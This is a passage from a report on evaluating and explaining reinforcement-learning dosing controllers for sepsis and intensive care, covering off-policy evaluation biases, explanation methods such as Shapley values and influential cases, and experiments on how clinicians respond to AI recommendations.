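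Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation instead. In a first comparison using the same reward, he found no evidence that any of the five families improved on doctors. He then studied one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, under further rewards based on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

| What the reward measured | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
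| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month disability, corrected for initial prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Three-month disability and early worsening, both corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year disability, corrected for initial prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The policy's apparent gain in the first two rows may reflect stroke severity rather than better treatment. A patient's disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start. Sicker patients also receive more intensive treatment, so a value estimate can wrongly attribute the effects of severity to treatment. To correct for this, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information that excluded treatment, and it accounted for 70% of the variation.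 When he rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted results, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A common sensitivity check had not revealed the distortion. The check estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away, and only a very strong one could have explained away the gain of +0.0101. But the distortion came from recorded severity that had entered through the reward, which the check doesn't cover.

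The corrected figures don't rule out a small benefit. The 95% interval around +0.0025 runs from −0.002 to +0.007, and Rhee estimates that the correction may remove up to 27% of a true effect. The estimate also changed considerably with the choice of correction, and was −0.0065 when the disability score was corrected but the penalty for early worsening was not. One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to 0.167 in these units, so even the +0.0101 equals only about 0.06 of a point. Most patients in these hospitals already received the treatment that guidelines recommend, which left little to improve. The study is therefore better evidence of how an evaluation can mislead than of whether RL could improve stroke care.

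Rhee also found that the algorithms' values for their own policies were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q evaluation, so an auditor shouldn't accept a controller's own Q-values as evidence of its performance. Under the standard reward, the doubly robust estimate of the gain differed from the fitted Q estimate by 0.055, about eight times the gain in question.

### Do newer evaluations of sepsis policies avoid the problem?

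Sepsis researchers still rely on these methods. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses weighted importance sampling to compare a model's policy with doctors' dosing in 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. It repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of the patients to obtain a confidence interval. Resampling shows how much the result depends on which patients were in the data, but it can't reveal a bias that all the resamples share, such as one caused by an unrecorded reason for treatment. The study also compares the policies separately in complex cases, which it identifies by four criteria. This is a sensible way to check whether easy patients produce the good score, but each subgroup has fewer patients whose treatment matched the policy.

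*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluates policies that use a language model to propose doses. Its main measure is a doubly robust estimate based on three evaluation models with different random starting points. The researchers trained these models separately from the one that helps select doses, so the same model doesn't both select and evaluate them. But all of the models were trained on the same kind of hospital records, here MIMIC-III. If those records omit why a doctor withheld fluid, the three evaluation models can produce similar estimates that are all wrong. Zhao therefore treats agreement between estimators as a useful diagnostic, but not as a justification for their shared assumptions.

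The choice of method can even decide whether RL appears to work. *Position* (Luo et al., 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied considerably with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined the states, actions and rewards. In some cases, policies that chose doses at random outscored the RL algorithms.

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes, since a researcher can run the same virtual patient twice with different doses. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tests a new evaluation method on a sepsis simulator built from MIMIC-III records. Because the true value of each policy is known in the simulator, the test can detect a poor evaluation method. But the simulator's responses to fluid and norepinephrine come from the same confounded records, and the paper states that its results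 do not test whether treatments work.

### What human inspection can and can't add

No score from past records can establish that a policy is safe, so developers and hospitals have to rely more on clinicians who examine its doses. Clinicians can catch errors that an average hides. A doctor would question a policy that gives no treatment at a blood pressure of 50. She may also recognise that a patient's vasopressor dose fell before death because treatment was being withdrawn, and tell the developers to remove such cases from the training data.

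But a reviewer checking the noon recommendation doesn't know how the patient would have fared with fluid either. She compares the dose with her training, with guidelines and with what she would have done, and other doctors might choose differently for the same patient. Her approval means the dose is consistent with accepted practice. If accepted practice is wrong, she will probably approve a controller that has copied the mistake.

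Reviewers have the most trouble judging a controller by inspection when it recommends unusual treatment, which is also where it might be most useful. Jeter and colleagues warned that the AI Clinician could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which they regarded as plainly harmful. Komorowski and colleagues answered that doctors don't know when it is best to start these drugs, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment brought shock under control more often. They accepted that the system might have learned some wrong decisions, but argued that it might also reveal useful treatment patterns that doctors rarely try. A reviewer can tell that an early vasopressor recommendation is unusual, but researchers would have to treat some patients that way and compare them with others, in stages leading up to a randomised trial, to find out whether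 such recommendations help.

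## What do explanations of a dose compute, and which of their claims can a clinician check?

For a simulation study with intensive care doctors, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) wrote four kinds of explanation for a sepsis dosing recommender (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). They were a sentence on how far the recommended dose outscored the alternatives, a forecast of short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training cases. The recommender was fictitious, but real reinforcement learning systems can produce all four.

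Each kind of explanation comes from a different calculation and makes a different claim. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it describes what the policy computes. Even a faithful explanation can mislead a doctor who misinterprets its numbers.

### Dividing a dose among the measurements

Feature attribution scores each measurement by its contribution to the output. A common version uses the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Each party gets a third of the credit because any two can pass a vote together and none can pass one alone.

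For a dosing policy, the players are the measurements and the payoff is the dose. Let v(C) be the dose the policy would give if it knew only the measurements in a set C. The Shapley value of measurement i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, n is the number of measurements, and |C| is the number of measurements in C. The result is the average change in the dose when i is added, taken over every order in which the policy could receive the measurements one at a time. Because 38 measurements form about 275 billion sets, in practice programs estimate the values by sampling.

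Shapley values are the only scores that meet four fairness conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the policy's dose when it has all the measurements and its dose when it has none. Two measurements get the same score if they always change the dose by the same amount as each other. A measurement that never changes the dose gets zero. If a policy is a weighted mixture of two others, its scores are the same weighted mixture of their scores.

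Suppose a policy adds 0.06 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute only when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. The patient meets both conditions at noon. If the program treats any measurement it hasn't revealed to the policy as normal, v is 0.06 when both measurements are revealed and 0 otherwise. Whichever measurement is revealed second therefore gets the whole 0.06. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.06 = 0.03.

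If either blood pressure or lactate were normal, the policy would add nothing to the dose. But a doctor who sees "low blood pressure +0.03, high lactate +0.03" could reasonably expect a normal lactate to halve the increase. If she suspects that the lactate sample was faulty, she might then halve the increase instead of removing it.

A second policy, which adds 0.06 when *either* measurement is abnormal, produces the same scores:

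| | Adds 0.06 only if both are abnormal | Adds 0.06 if either is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of blood pressure | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value of lactate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Increase left after correcting one of them | 0 | 0.06 |

Beechey and colleagues describe a similar case in which a vehicle turns right if it sees either of two cues on a road sign, and each cue gets half the credit. The scores are correct for both policies but don't show how the measurements combine. *ISeeU* (2019), a paper on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, argues for Shapley values over methods that hide one input at a time, because Shapley values take interactions between inputs into account and those methods can't. But the interaction is no longer visible once the program has averaged it into one number per measurement. Listing the dose for all four combinations of blood pressure and lactate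 would show the doctor the rule, but the list quickly becomes too long as measurements are added.

The scores also depend on what the program substitutes for an unknown measurement. Suppose it averages over other patients instead of assuming normal values. If 20% of those patients have low blood pressure and 50%, independently, have high lactate, the expected increase is 0.006 with neither measurement known, 0.03 with only blood pressure known, 0.012 with only lactate known, and 0.06 with both known. Although the rule treats the two measurements alike, blood pressure now scores 0.036, twice lactate's 0.018, because low blood pressure is rarer in this group.

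When measurements are correlated, developers can draw the missing values from patients with the same known values, but Beechey and colleagues note that this can give credit to a measurement the policy never uses. If developers instead ignore the correlation, the program may test the policy on combinations of measurements that no patient could have.

An attribution can also explain the wrong output. If older age lowers the Q-value of every dose by the same amount, an attribution of the Q-value will rank age highly even though age has no effect on which dose has the highest Q-value. An earlier paper by the same team, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), points out that such attributions explain the value function as a predictor, without considering how the measurements affect behaviour. Zuo (2025), in *Why the Agent Made That Decision*, trains an explainer to contrast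 the chosen action with the alternatives, which is closer to a doctor's question of why the controller recommended norepinephrine and not fluid.

### Importance scores from a second model

Some importance scores come from a second model trained to predict the policy's choices. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used records of 11,378 intensive care patients to develop a deep policy that sets calories, protein and water for tube feeding every four hours. To find what drove its choices, they trained random forests, each of which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the policy's dose levels from the patient's measurements. They then shuffled one measurement at a time among the patients and recorded how much less accurate the forests became. They did the same for the clinicians' choices.

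Body weight and the time since feeding began ranked highest for both the policy and the clinicians. The forests for the policy relied more on urine output, creatinine and other signs of organ function than the forests for the clinicians did. Tan and colleagues concluded that the policy adapts feeding to the patient's physiology instead of following fixed weight-based rules.

The scores support that conclusion only if the forests behave like the policy, and the paper doesn't report how often the forests' predictions matched the policy's choices. The policy also received the amounts of food and water already given, but Tan and colleagues withheld these from the forests to focus on clinically meaningful factors. If the policy mostly continues the previous dose, the forests would be predicting from measurements that track that dose, such as the time since feeding began, and those measurements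 would look more important than they are.

Shuffling can also mislead when inputs are correlated. DeepEN receives systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure as separate inputs. When only one is shuffled, a forest can still use the other two, so blood pressure may appear unimportant even if the policy depends on it.

The importance scores also don't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the dose. Tan and colleagues call the importance of weight clinically expected because guidelines base feeding on weight, but DeepEN's doses are already per kilogram. Guidelines do recommend fewer calories per kilogram for very obese patients. The policy may have learned this, or it may have learned a habit of feeding large and small patients at similar rates, and weight would have a high importance score in either case.

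Tan and colleagues used the same method in their sepsis study, where they learned a reward from discharge summaries. They used separate random forests for fluids and vasopressors. Some developers use a single decision tree as a readable copy of a network, but a random forest is too large to read.

### Differences in value and forecasts of outcome

A Q-value difference is the simplest explanation to compute. The program subtracts the value of one dose from the value of another. The doctor can see from the difference when two doses have nearly equal values, but she may read it as the benefit of the dose itself, although it also depends on later doses and on how the developers trained the policy.

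DeepEN, for example, uses conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = α × (average Q-value over all doses − Q-value of the dose the clinician gave)

Training reduces the penalty by raising the values of doses that clinicians gave and lowering the rest. If two doses work equally well but clinicians gave one of them ten times as often, the common dose will tend to get the higher value. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.5 after trying four settings from 0.01 to 1. The difference on the screen combines estimated benefit with how common the dose was, and the clinician can't separate the two.

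Developers sometimes make Q-values easier to interpret by relating them to mortality. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* reports the average mortality in each of twenty ranges of Q-value. Tan and colleagues plotted a similar curve for DeepEN, in which observed mortality fell as the Q-values of the clinicians' doses rose. They used it to convert the policy's estimated value into a mortality of 18.8%, compared with 22.8% for clinicians. The curve shows that Q-values can rank patients by risk, but not that changing a patient's dose would change their risk accordingly, because patients with high values may have been less ill to begin with.

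A forecast of a short-term outcome is easier to test. A model might predict that the noon patient's blood pressure will be 68 at four o'clock with norepinephrine and 63 with fluid, and the doctor can check the monitor then. Other effects take longer to appear. In DeepEN's reward, Tan and colleagues scored glucose over the 4 hours after a feeding decision, phosphate from 8 to 16 hours and sodium from 12 to 24 hours. By then, insulin and other treatments may also have affected the results. A mortality forecast is harder still to test, because a patient's survival is compatible with a predicted risk of either 14% or 17%.

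An accurate blood pressure forecast may not be the reason a controller chose a dose. A deep Q-network can choose a dose without predicting blood pressure, so the forecast often comes from a separate model. If that model predicts a pressure of 68 mmHg at four o'clock, the prediction could prove correct even if the policy chose norepinephrine for some other reason.

### Influential cases and charts of alternatives

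To measure the influence of a past case, a program removes it from the data and recalculates the result. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, applied this idea to the estimated value of a whole policy. The influence of record j is

Iⱼ = v₋ⱼ − v

where v is the estimate from all the records and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without record j. They flagged any single step of treatment whose removal changed the estimate by more than 5%.

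A test of the method used 6,863 recorded steps from 346 intensive care patients treated for low blood pressure. The method flagged six steps, which an intensive care specialist helped to examine. In one, the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but the patient received no treatment, and removing this step changed the estimate by 29%. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the specialist judged the reading to be a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another step, treatment seemed to come too late after a sudden decline, and the specialist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected each error, that step was no longer influential.

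This is a good use of clinical knowledge, because a doctor can judge whether a recorded course of illness is believable. At the bedside, however, she may mistake three influential training cases for the three patients most like her own, although a case can be influential because it is unusual. Gottesman and colleagues found that influence falls as the number of similar records rises, so an error repeated across many similar records could escape a search that removes one record at a time. They also found that three evaluation methods identified different patients as the most influential in the same simulated data.

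A chart of alternative doses can show the estimated value of each dose next to the number of patients the estimate is based on. A doctor who sees that an estimated survival of 100% is based on only three patients has reason not to rely on it, because the 95% confidence interval for three survivors out of three extends down to 29%.

Support counts also need context. In DeepEN, clinicians had given only 51 of the 64 possible combinations of calories, protein and water, and each of those 51 appeared in between 147 and 21,268 recorded steps. Patients contributed about 20 steps each on average, so the 147 steps may come from far fewer than 147 people. The counts also cover every kind of patient. To count only patients similar to the one being treated, developers have to define "similar", and a looser definition gives a larger but less relevant count. A high count shows that clinicians often chose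 the dose, but it doesn't show that the dose worked.

Other charts summarise a whole policy's doses. One in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty* shows that the policy chose the highest fluid volumes for patients in septic shock more often than clinicians did. A safety engineer can investigate that tendency, but a doctor can't use the chart to determine whether her own patient needs the fluid.

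### Sequences of doses that would have scored better

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different. Anyone who can run the policy can verify an explanation that changes the patient's measurements, such as "with a normal lactate, the policy would have added no norepinephrine". An explanation that changes the treatment requires a prediction of how the patient would have responded.

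Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, did the latter for insulin, with doses that can take any value within a range. Given a recorded sequence of doses, their method looks for another sequence that starts from the same condition, earns a higher total reward and changes the doses as little as possible. They measure the change as

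D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| ÷ (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the original dose at step t, a′ₜ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method trains a new policy in a simulator of type 1 diabetes to maximise the reward minus λD, where λ sets how strongly to discourage changes.

In one example, a virtual patient receives insulin every three minutes for an hour. The original doses have a reward of 12.8, and an alternative sequence has a reward of 13.7. The distance between the two sequences is 1.13, which is an average change of about 6% per dose over 20 doses. The alternative also follows a fixed rule to give 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

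Dong and colleagues tested the method on 18 one-hour sequences in each of two settings, one with a single virtual patient and one with several. They compared the method's best alternatives with those from rerunning the original policy, and counted how often the gain in reward outweighed any extra change in the doses.

| Doses when glucose was below 100 mg/dL | One virtual patient | Several virtual patients |
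|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 67% | 86% |
| Fixed at 0.03 units | 52% | 65% |
| Left to the original policy | 0% | 41% |

The team also tested the method on a spacecraft-landing game. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, across the two tasks, the method found a higher-scoring sequence in "over 50–80%" of test cases. However, rerunning the original policy in the game also produced a higher score in 61% of cases in one setting and 50% in the other. Finding a better sequence is therefore weak evidence that the original actions were poor.

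The distance formula can also understate clinical differences. If δ is negligible, raising a dose from 1 unit to 2 counts the same as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. A higher reward means a better glucose score in the simulator, which may respond differently from the real patient. Developers could use such sequences to find weaknesses in a policy, and investigators could use them to form hypotheses after an injury, but the sequences don't explain why the policy chose the original doses.

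### How to test faithfulness

Papers on medical AI now routinely include explanations. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes in sepsis rather than choose doses. Sixty-four of the studies included some kind of explanation, but only three included a prospective evaluation.

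The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the inputs and run the policy again. If an explanation ranks lactate first and temperature last, changing the lactate should usually affect the dose more than changing the temperature. Testers should also change measurements in pairs, because changing one at a time can miss an effect. In the either-abnormal policy, correcting only the lactate doesn't change the dose, which could wrongly suggest that lactate is irrelevant. The altered inputs must also describe a possible patient, which they don't if the mean blood pressure is lowered while the systolic and diastolic pressures stay the same.

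Another test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. If a method describes what the network learned, its explanation should change clearly when the weights are randomized.

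The same work included a second check, in which a network trains on randomly assigned labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that a network trained this way on handwritten digits could do no better than guess, but many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for an image of a zero. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

A clinician cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the policy by judging whether it is medically plausible. A list of important inputs headed by blood pressure and lactate would look sensible for almost any sepsis policy, even one with random weights. And a faithful explanation of a bad policy should look strange. If a policy had learned to lower the vasopressor dose as patients approached death, a faithful explanation would link the low dose to signs of dying. An auditor who preferred explanations that matched medical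 expectations might reject the one that revealed the fault.

Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations from a variant of SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, changed when the model's weights were randomised. Such a method can pass the test and still assign 0.03 each to blood pressure and lactate, so the doctor has to guess how the two combine.

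### Who can check each claim

The table below sorts the claims by who can check them and when. The classification is this report's own, based on the material above.

| Who can check, and when | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician at the bedside, now | The inputs are correct | Compare them with the monitor, the chart and the patient |
| | The dose is within the usual range | Compare it with the local protocol |
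| | No relevant finding is missing | Examine the patient and look through the full list of inputs |
| The clinician, within hours | Blood pressure will respond as predicted | Read the monitor at the predicted time |
| Analysts with the data and the model | Clinicians often gave this dose to similar patients | Count the cases and vary the definition of similar |
| | The recommendation is stable | Retrain the policy and compare the doses |
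| | The explanation is faithful | Change the inputs and randomise the network |
| Nobody, for a single patient | The patient is more likely to survive with this dose than with another | No observation of this patient can settle it |

A doctor can check a controller's inputs at the bedside without understanding the network. She might notice that a blood pressure reading of 60 came from a badly fitting cuff, or that the patient has been sweating all night and the controller has no input for sweating. A list of the five most important measurements doesn't help her much with missing findings, because she can't tell whether an absent item was unimportant or was never an input. A full list of the inputs with their current values would help more.

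If blood pressure rises from 60 to 68 as forecast, the doctor still learns little about whether fluid would have been worse, because norepinephrine usually raises blood pressure. A failed forecast is more useful. If the pressure is still 60 at four o'clock, the doctor has reason to check the infusion line and reconsider the diagnosis. Analysts can also compare hundreds of the model's forecasts with what happened to find out whether they are reliable on average.

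Analysts can do much of their work before the controller reaches the ward. They might train 20 versions of the policy from different random starting weights and find that 18 recommend norepinephrine for patients like this one, and the screen could show that figure. They can also vary the developers' choices. When Tan and colleagues changed how much DeepEN's reward depended on short-term laboratory results, estimated mortality under the policy ranged from 18.8% to 22.1%. Even if the retrained versions agree, the dose could be wrong, because they would all share any bias in the records.

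The last row includes the claims a doctor most wants to verify. Differences in Q-values and in forecast mortality both compare the patient's prospects under two treatments, but the doctor will see the result of only one.

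## What do clinicians do when they are shown explanations?

In the experiments so far, explanations have changed how clinicians rate a controller's advice more than they have changed the doses clinicians choose. Doctors stop most of the grossly dangerous recommendations, apparently because the dose itself looks wrong. They catch subtler errors less reliably, and nobody has properly tested whether explanations help with those. All the experiments used past records, written cases or a mannequin, so none affected a real patient's treatment.

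### Most clinicians take part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who are not doctors but make many of the same decisions. Each clinician thought aloud on a video call while deciding how to treat four patients from the database. The team chose moments when the system disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

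The clinicians chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. They treated the first patient without advice. For the second they saw a written recommendation, and for the third they also saw a chart of five important measurements. For the fourth, a different chart compared five treatments by estimated value and showed how often clinicians had given each one.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the gap is two decisions and could easily be due to chance. The ratings are also uncertain, because every clinician saw the displays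 in the same order and may have come to like the system more with practice.

The recordings showed four ways of using the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | The advice never changed a decision |
| Negotiated | 12 | They accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others |
| Considered | 3 | They either followed a recommendation or decided alone |
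| Relied | 2 | They accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The negotiators accepted the advice on one drug but not the other in 14 of their 36 decisions. One was about to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give some as well. Another agreed with the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid for a couple of hours first. Experience didn't explain the patterns, and both clinicians who always relied on the advice were senior doctors.

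A controller is harder to audit when clinicians follow its advice only in part. With advice, clinicians agreed less often with the choice most of the senior doctors had made unaided (50% of decisions, down from 63%). Of the 36 decisions that differed from that choice, only six fully matched the system's recommendation. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that a patient may receive a compromise between the controller's dose and the doctor's. An off-policy estimate of how the controller would perform if doctors followed it exactly is of little use for judging such compromises.

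The chart of measurements also caused a misunderstanding. One clinician asked why a low blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function and hydration, should favour fluid over a vasopressor, found no answer, and rejected the recommendation. The chart couldn't have answered the question because it showed which measurements had placed the patient in a group, not why the system preferred one treatment for that group.

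Other objections concerned choices the developers had made before training. The middle of the five fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Clinicians found four-hour steps reasonable for stable patients, but several wouldn't commit to a riskier treatment for that long without checking its effect. Eleven wanted bedside information that the system lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or how the patient's blood pressure responded to having their legs raised. A better explanation of how the policy reached its dose would not have answered any of these objections.

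### Does an explanation change the dose?

Nagendran and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023 with 86 intensive care doctors, who had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor on a computer, first for four practice patients and then for 12 drawn from a pool of 24 real patients. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the patient's data alone, the data with a chart of doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the data with a recommendation from the AI Clinician, and the data with a recommendation and an explanation. The team then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

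| Added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's recommendation, with or without the explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation made no clear difference. Doctors spent 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

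These figures count changes in either direction, so they measure influence, not improvement. The result also applies to only one simple kind of explanation, a list of the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned group. Like the chart in the think-aloud study, the list explained the grouping rather than the dose. A measurement could top the list because it was typical of the group, even if it was irrelevant to the choice between fluid and vasopressor. Several doctors complained that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The recommendation alone may also have already moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go.

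Simply mentioning a treatment can influence a doctor. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. The study used seven displays, which offered information such as a patient's unusual measurements, a forecast of risk, other clinicians' choices or a direct recommendation. Every display used for one case mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display for that case, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine did. Only one of the six who saw no display considered them.

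The numbers are small, but the displays gave different information about diuretics, so the mention of diuretics may itself have prompted doctors to consider them. A chart of alternative doses could also lead a doctor to consider a treatment, even if developers intend it as background to the recommendation.

### Stopping dangerous advice

Explanations might matter most when the advice is dangerous. In theory, a doctor who sees a poor reason for a dose will question the dose. A team at Imperial College London tested this in a simulated intensive care ward and reported the experiment in two papers.

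Festor and colleagues had 38 doctors each visit six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin the doctor could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, then saw a recommendation with four explanations on a large screen and could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended treatment automatically.

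Each doctor saw four of the invented recommendations that were safe and two that were unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior or second opinion. The 83% is fairer to compare with the 29%, because both count only recommendations that doctors stopped themselves, but the paper's abstract uses the 92%. Counting requests for another opinion as stops also assumes that the colleague would have rejected the advice, which the experiment didn't test.

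A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, but a controller in use would presumably make far fewer extreme errors. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the experiment. They would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and about 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one in 18 of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. Doctors would probably trust a system more if it was usually right, which would reduce unnecessary stops but could also lead them to miss more unsafe recommendations.

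Doctors who recognise bad advice may still move towards it. The team measured influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chooses 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. That doctor has rejected most of the advice but still nearly doubled the dose. Influence scores didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, while fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice. In the reported examples, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

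Colleagues could also sway a decision. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

The second paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), examined where the doctors looked, using data from the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses had worked properly. Doctors fixated on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Festor and colleagues also found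 that doctors didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

These results fit the view that doctors spotted the dangerous doses without much help from the explanations. A doctor doesn't need a list of important measurements to see that a patient with high blood pressure shouldn't receive a large dose of a drug that raises it. But the experiment couldn't show whether a good explanation would help, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. They contained no clue that the dose was wrong, so doctors had little to gain by studying them.

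### Different doctors, different doses

Doctors may have reasonably disagreed with some of the safe recommendations they stopped. Before they saw any advice, the doctors in the simulation prescribed a wide range of doses for identical patients. Among the 19 with eye-tracking data, the average distance from the group's mean fluid dose was 217 mL per hour, which would add up to almost 900 mL over four hours. Doctors whose first doses were far from the group's average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

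*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a larger experiment, found similar variation. In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians were given written cases with 14 to 16 treatment options each. Doctors without advice chose an average of 7.7 different ones per case. Five specialists, each with at least 15 years in intensive care, had also rated every option from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful). Their first ratings for 28 of the 88 options were so far apart that they had to discuss them and agree on a score.

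Advice can make treatment more or less uniform. In the 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues found that doses varied less when the additional information pointed to a lower dose than doctors would otherwise have chosen, and more when it pointed to a higher one. A hospital that installs a controller to reduce variation might therefore increase it for some patients.

### Errors that are harder to see

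An extreme overdose stands out even though doctors' doses vary widely, but a smaller error can be hard to spot. If a controller recommends half a litre too much fluid for a patient with a weak heart, some of the doctor's colleagues might give the same dose.

The experiment with 228 physicians used advice closer to this kind. Its six cases involved conflicting signs, such as borderline blood pressure in patients with heart failure who had already received a lot of fluid. The advice came from a real model, which found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, compared their death rates under 12 treatments, and recommended the treatment with the lowest rate. In past records, the model's policy had scored better than doctors' decisions overall. Among the groups the team defined as complex, it had scored better only for patients with high organ failure scores.

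Physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician received no advice on one randomly chosen case. The team counted how often physicians chose one of the options the specialists had rated highest for that patient.

| Advice | Physicians' best-rated choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
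| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by following it every time, and better than physicians who saw options to avoid. But none of the three kinds of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. The specialists' ratings are also only expert opinion.

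The team then examined how physicians had corrected poor recommendations. Physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, however, physicians also tended to choose a neighbouring option, such as the same fluid with one more step of vasopressor. These options were much more likely to have the top rating than options further away.

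This adjustment may work less well elsewhere, because the best treatment in the study's cases often happened to be close to the poor recommendation. If a controller recommended stopping all fluid for a patient who needed more than a litre, a small adjustment would still leave the patient undertreated. The team also added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs to be confirmed with new cases.

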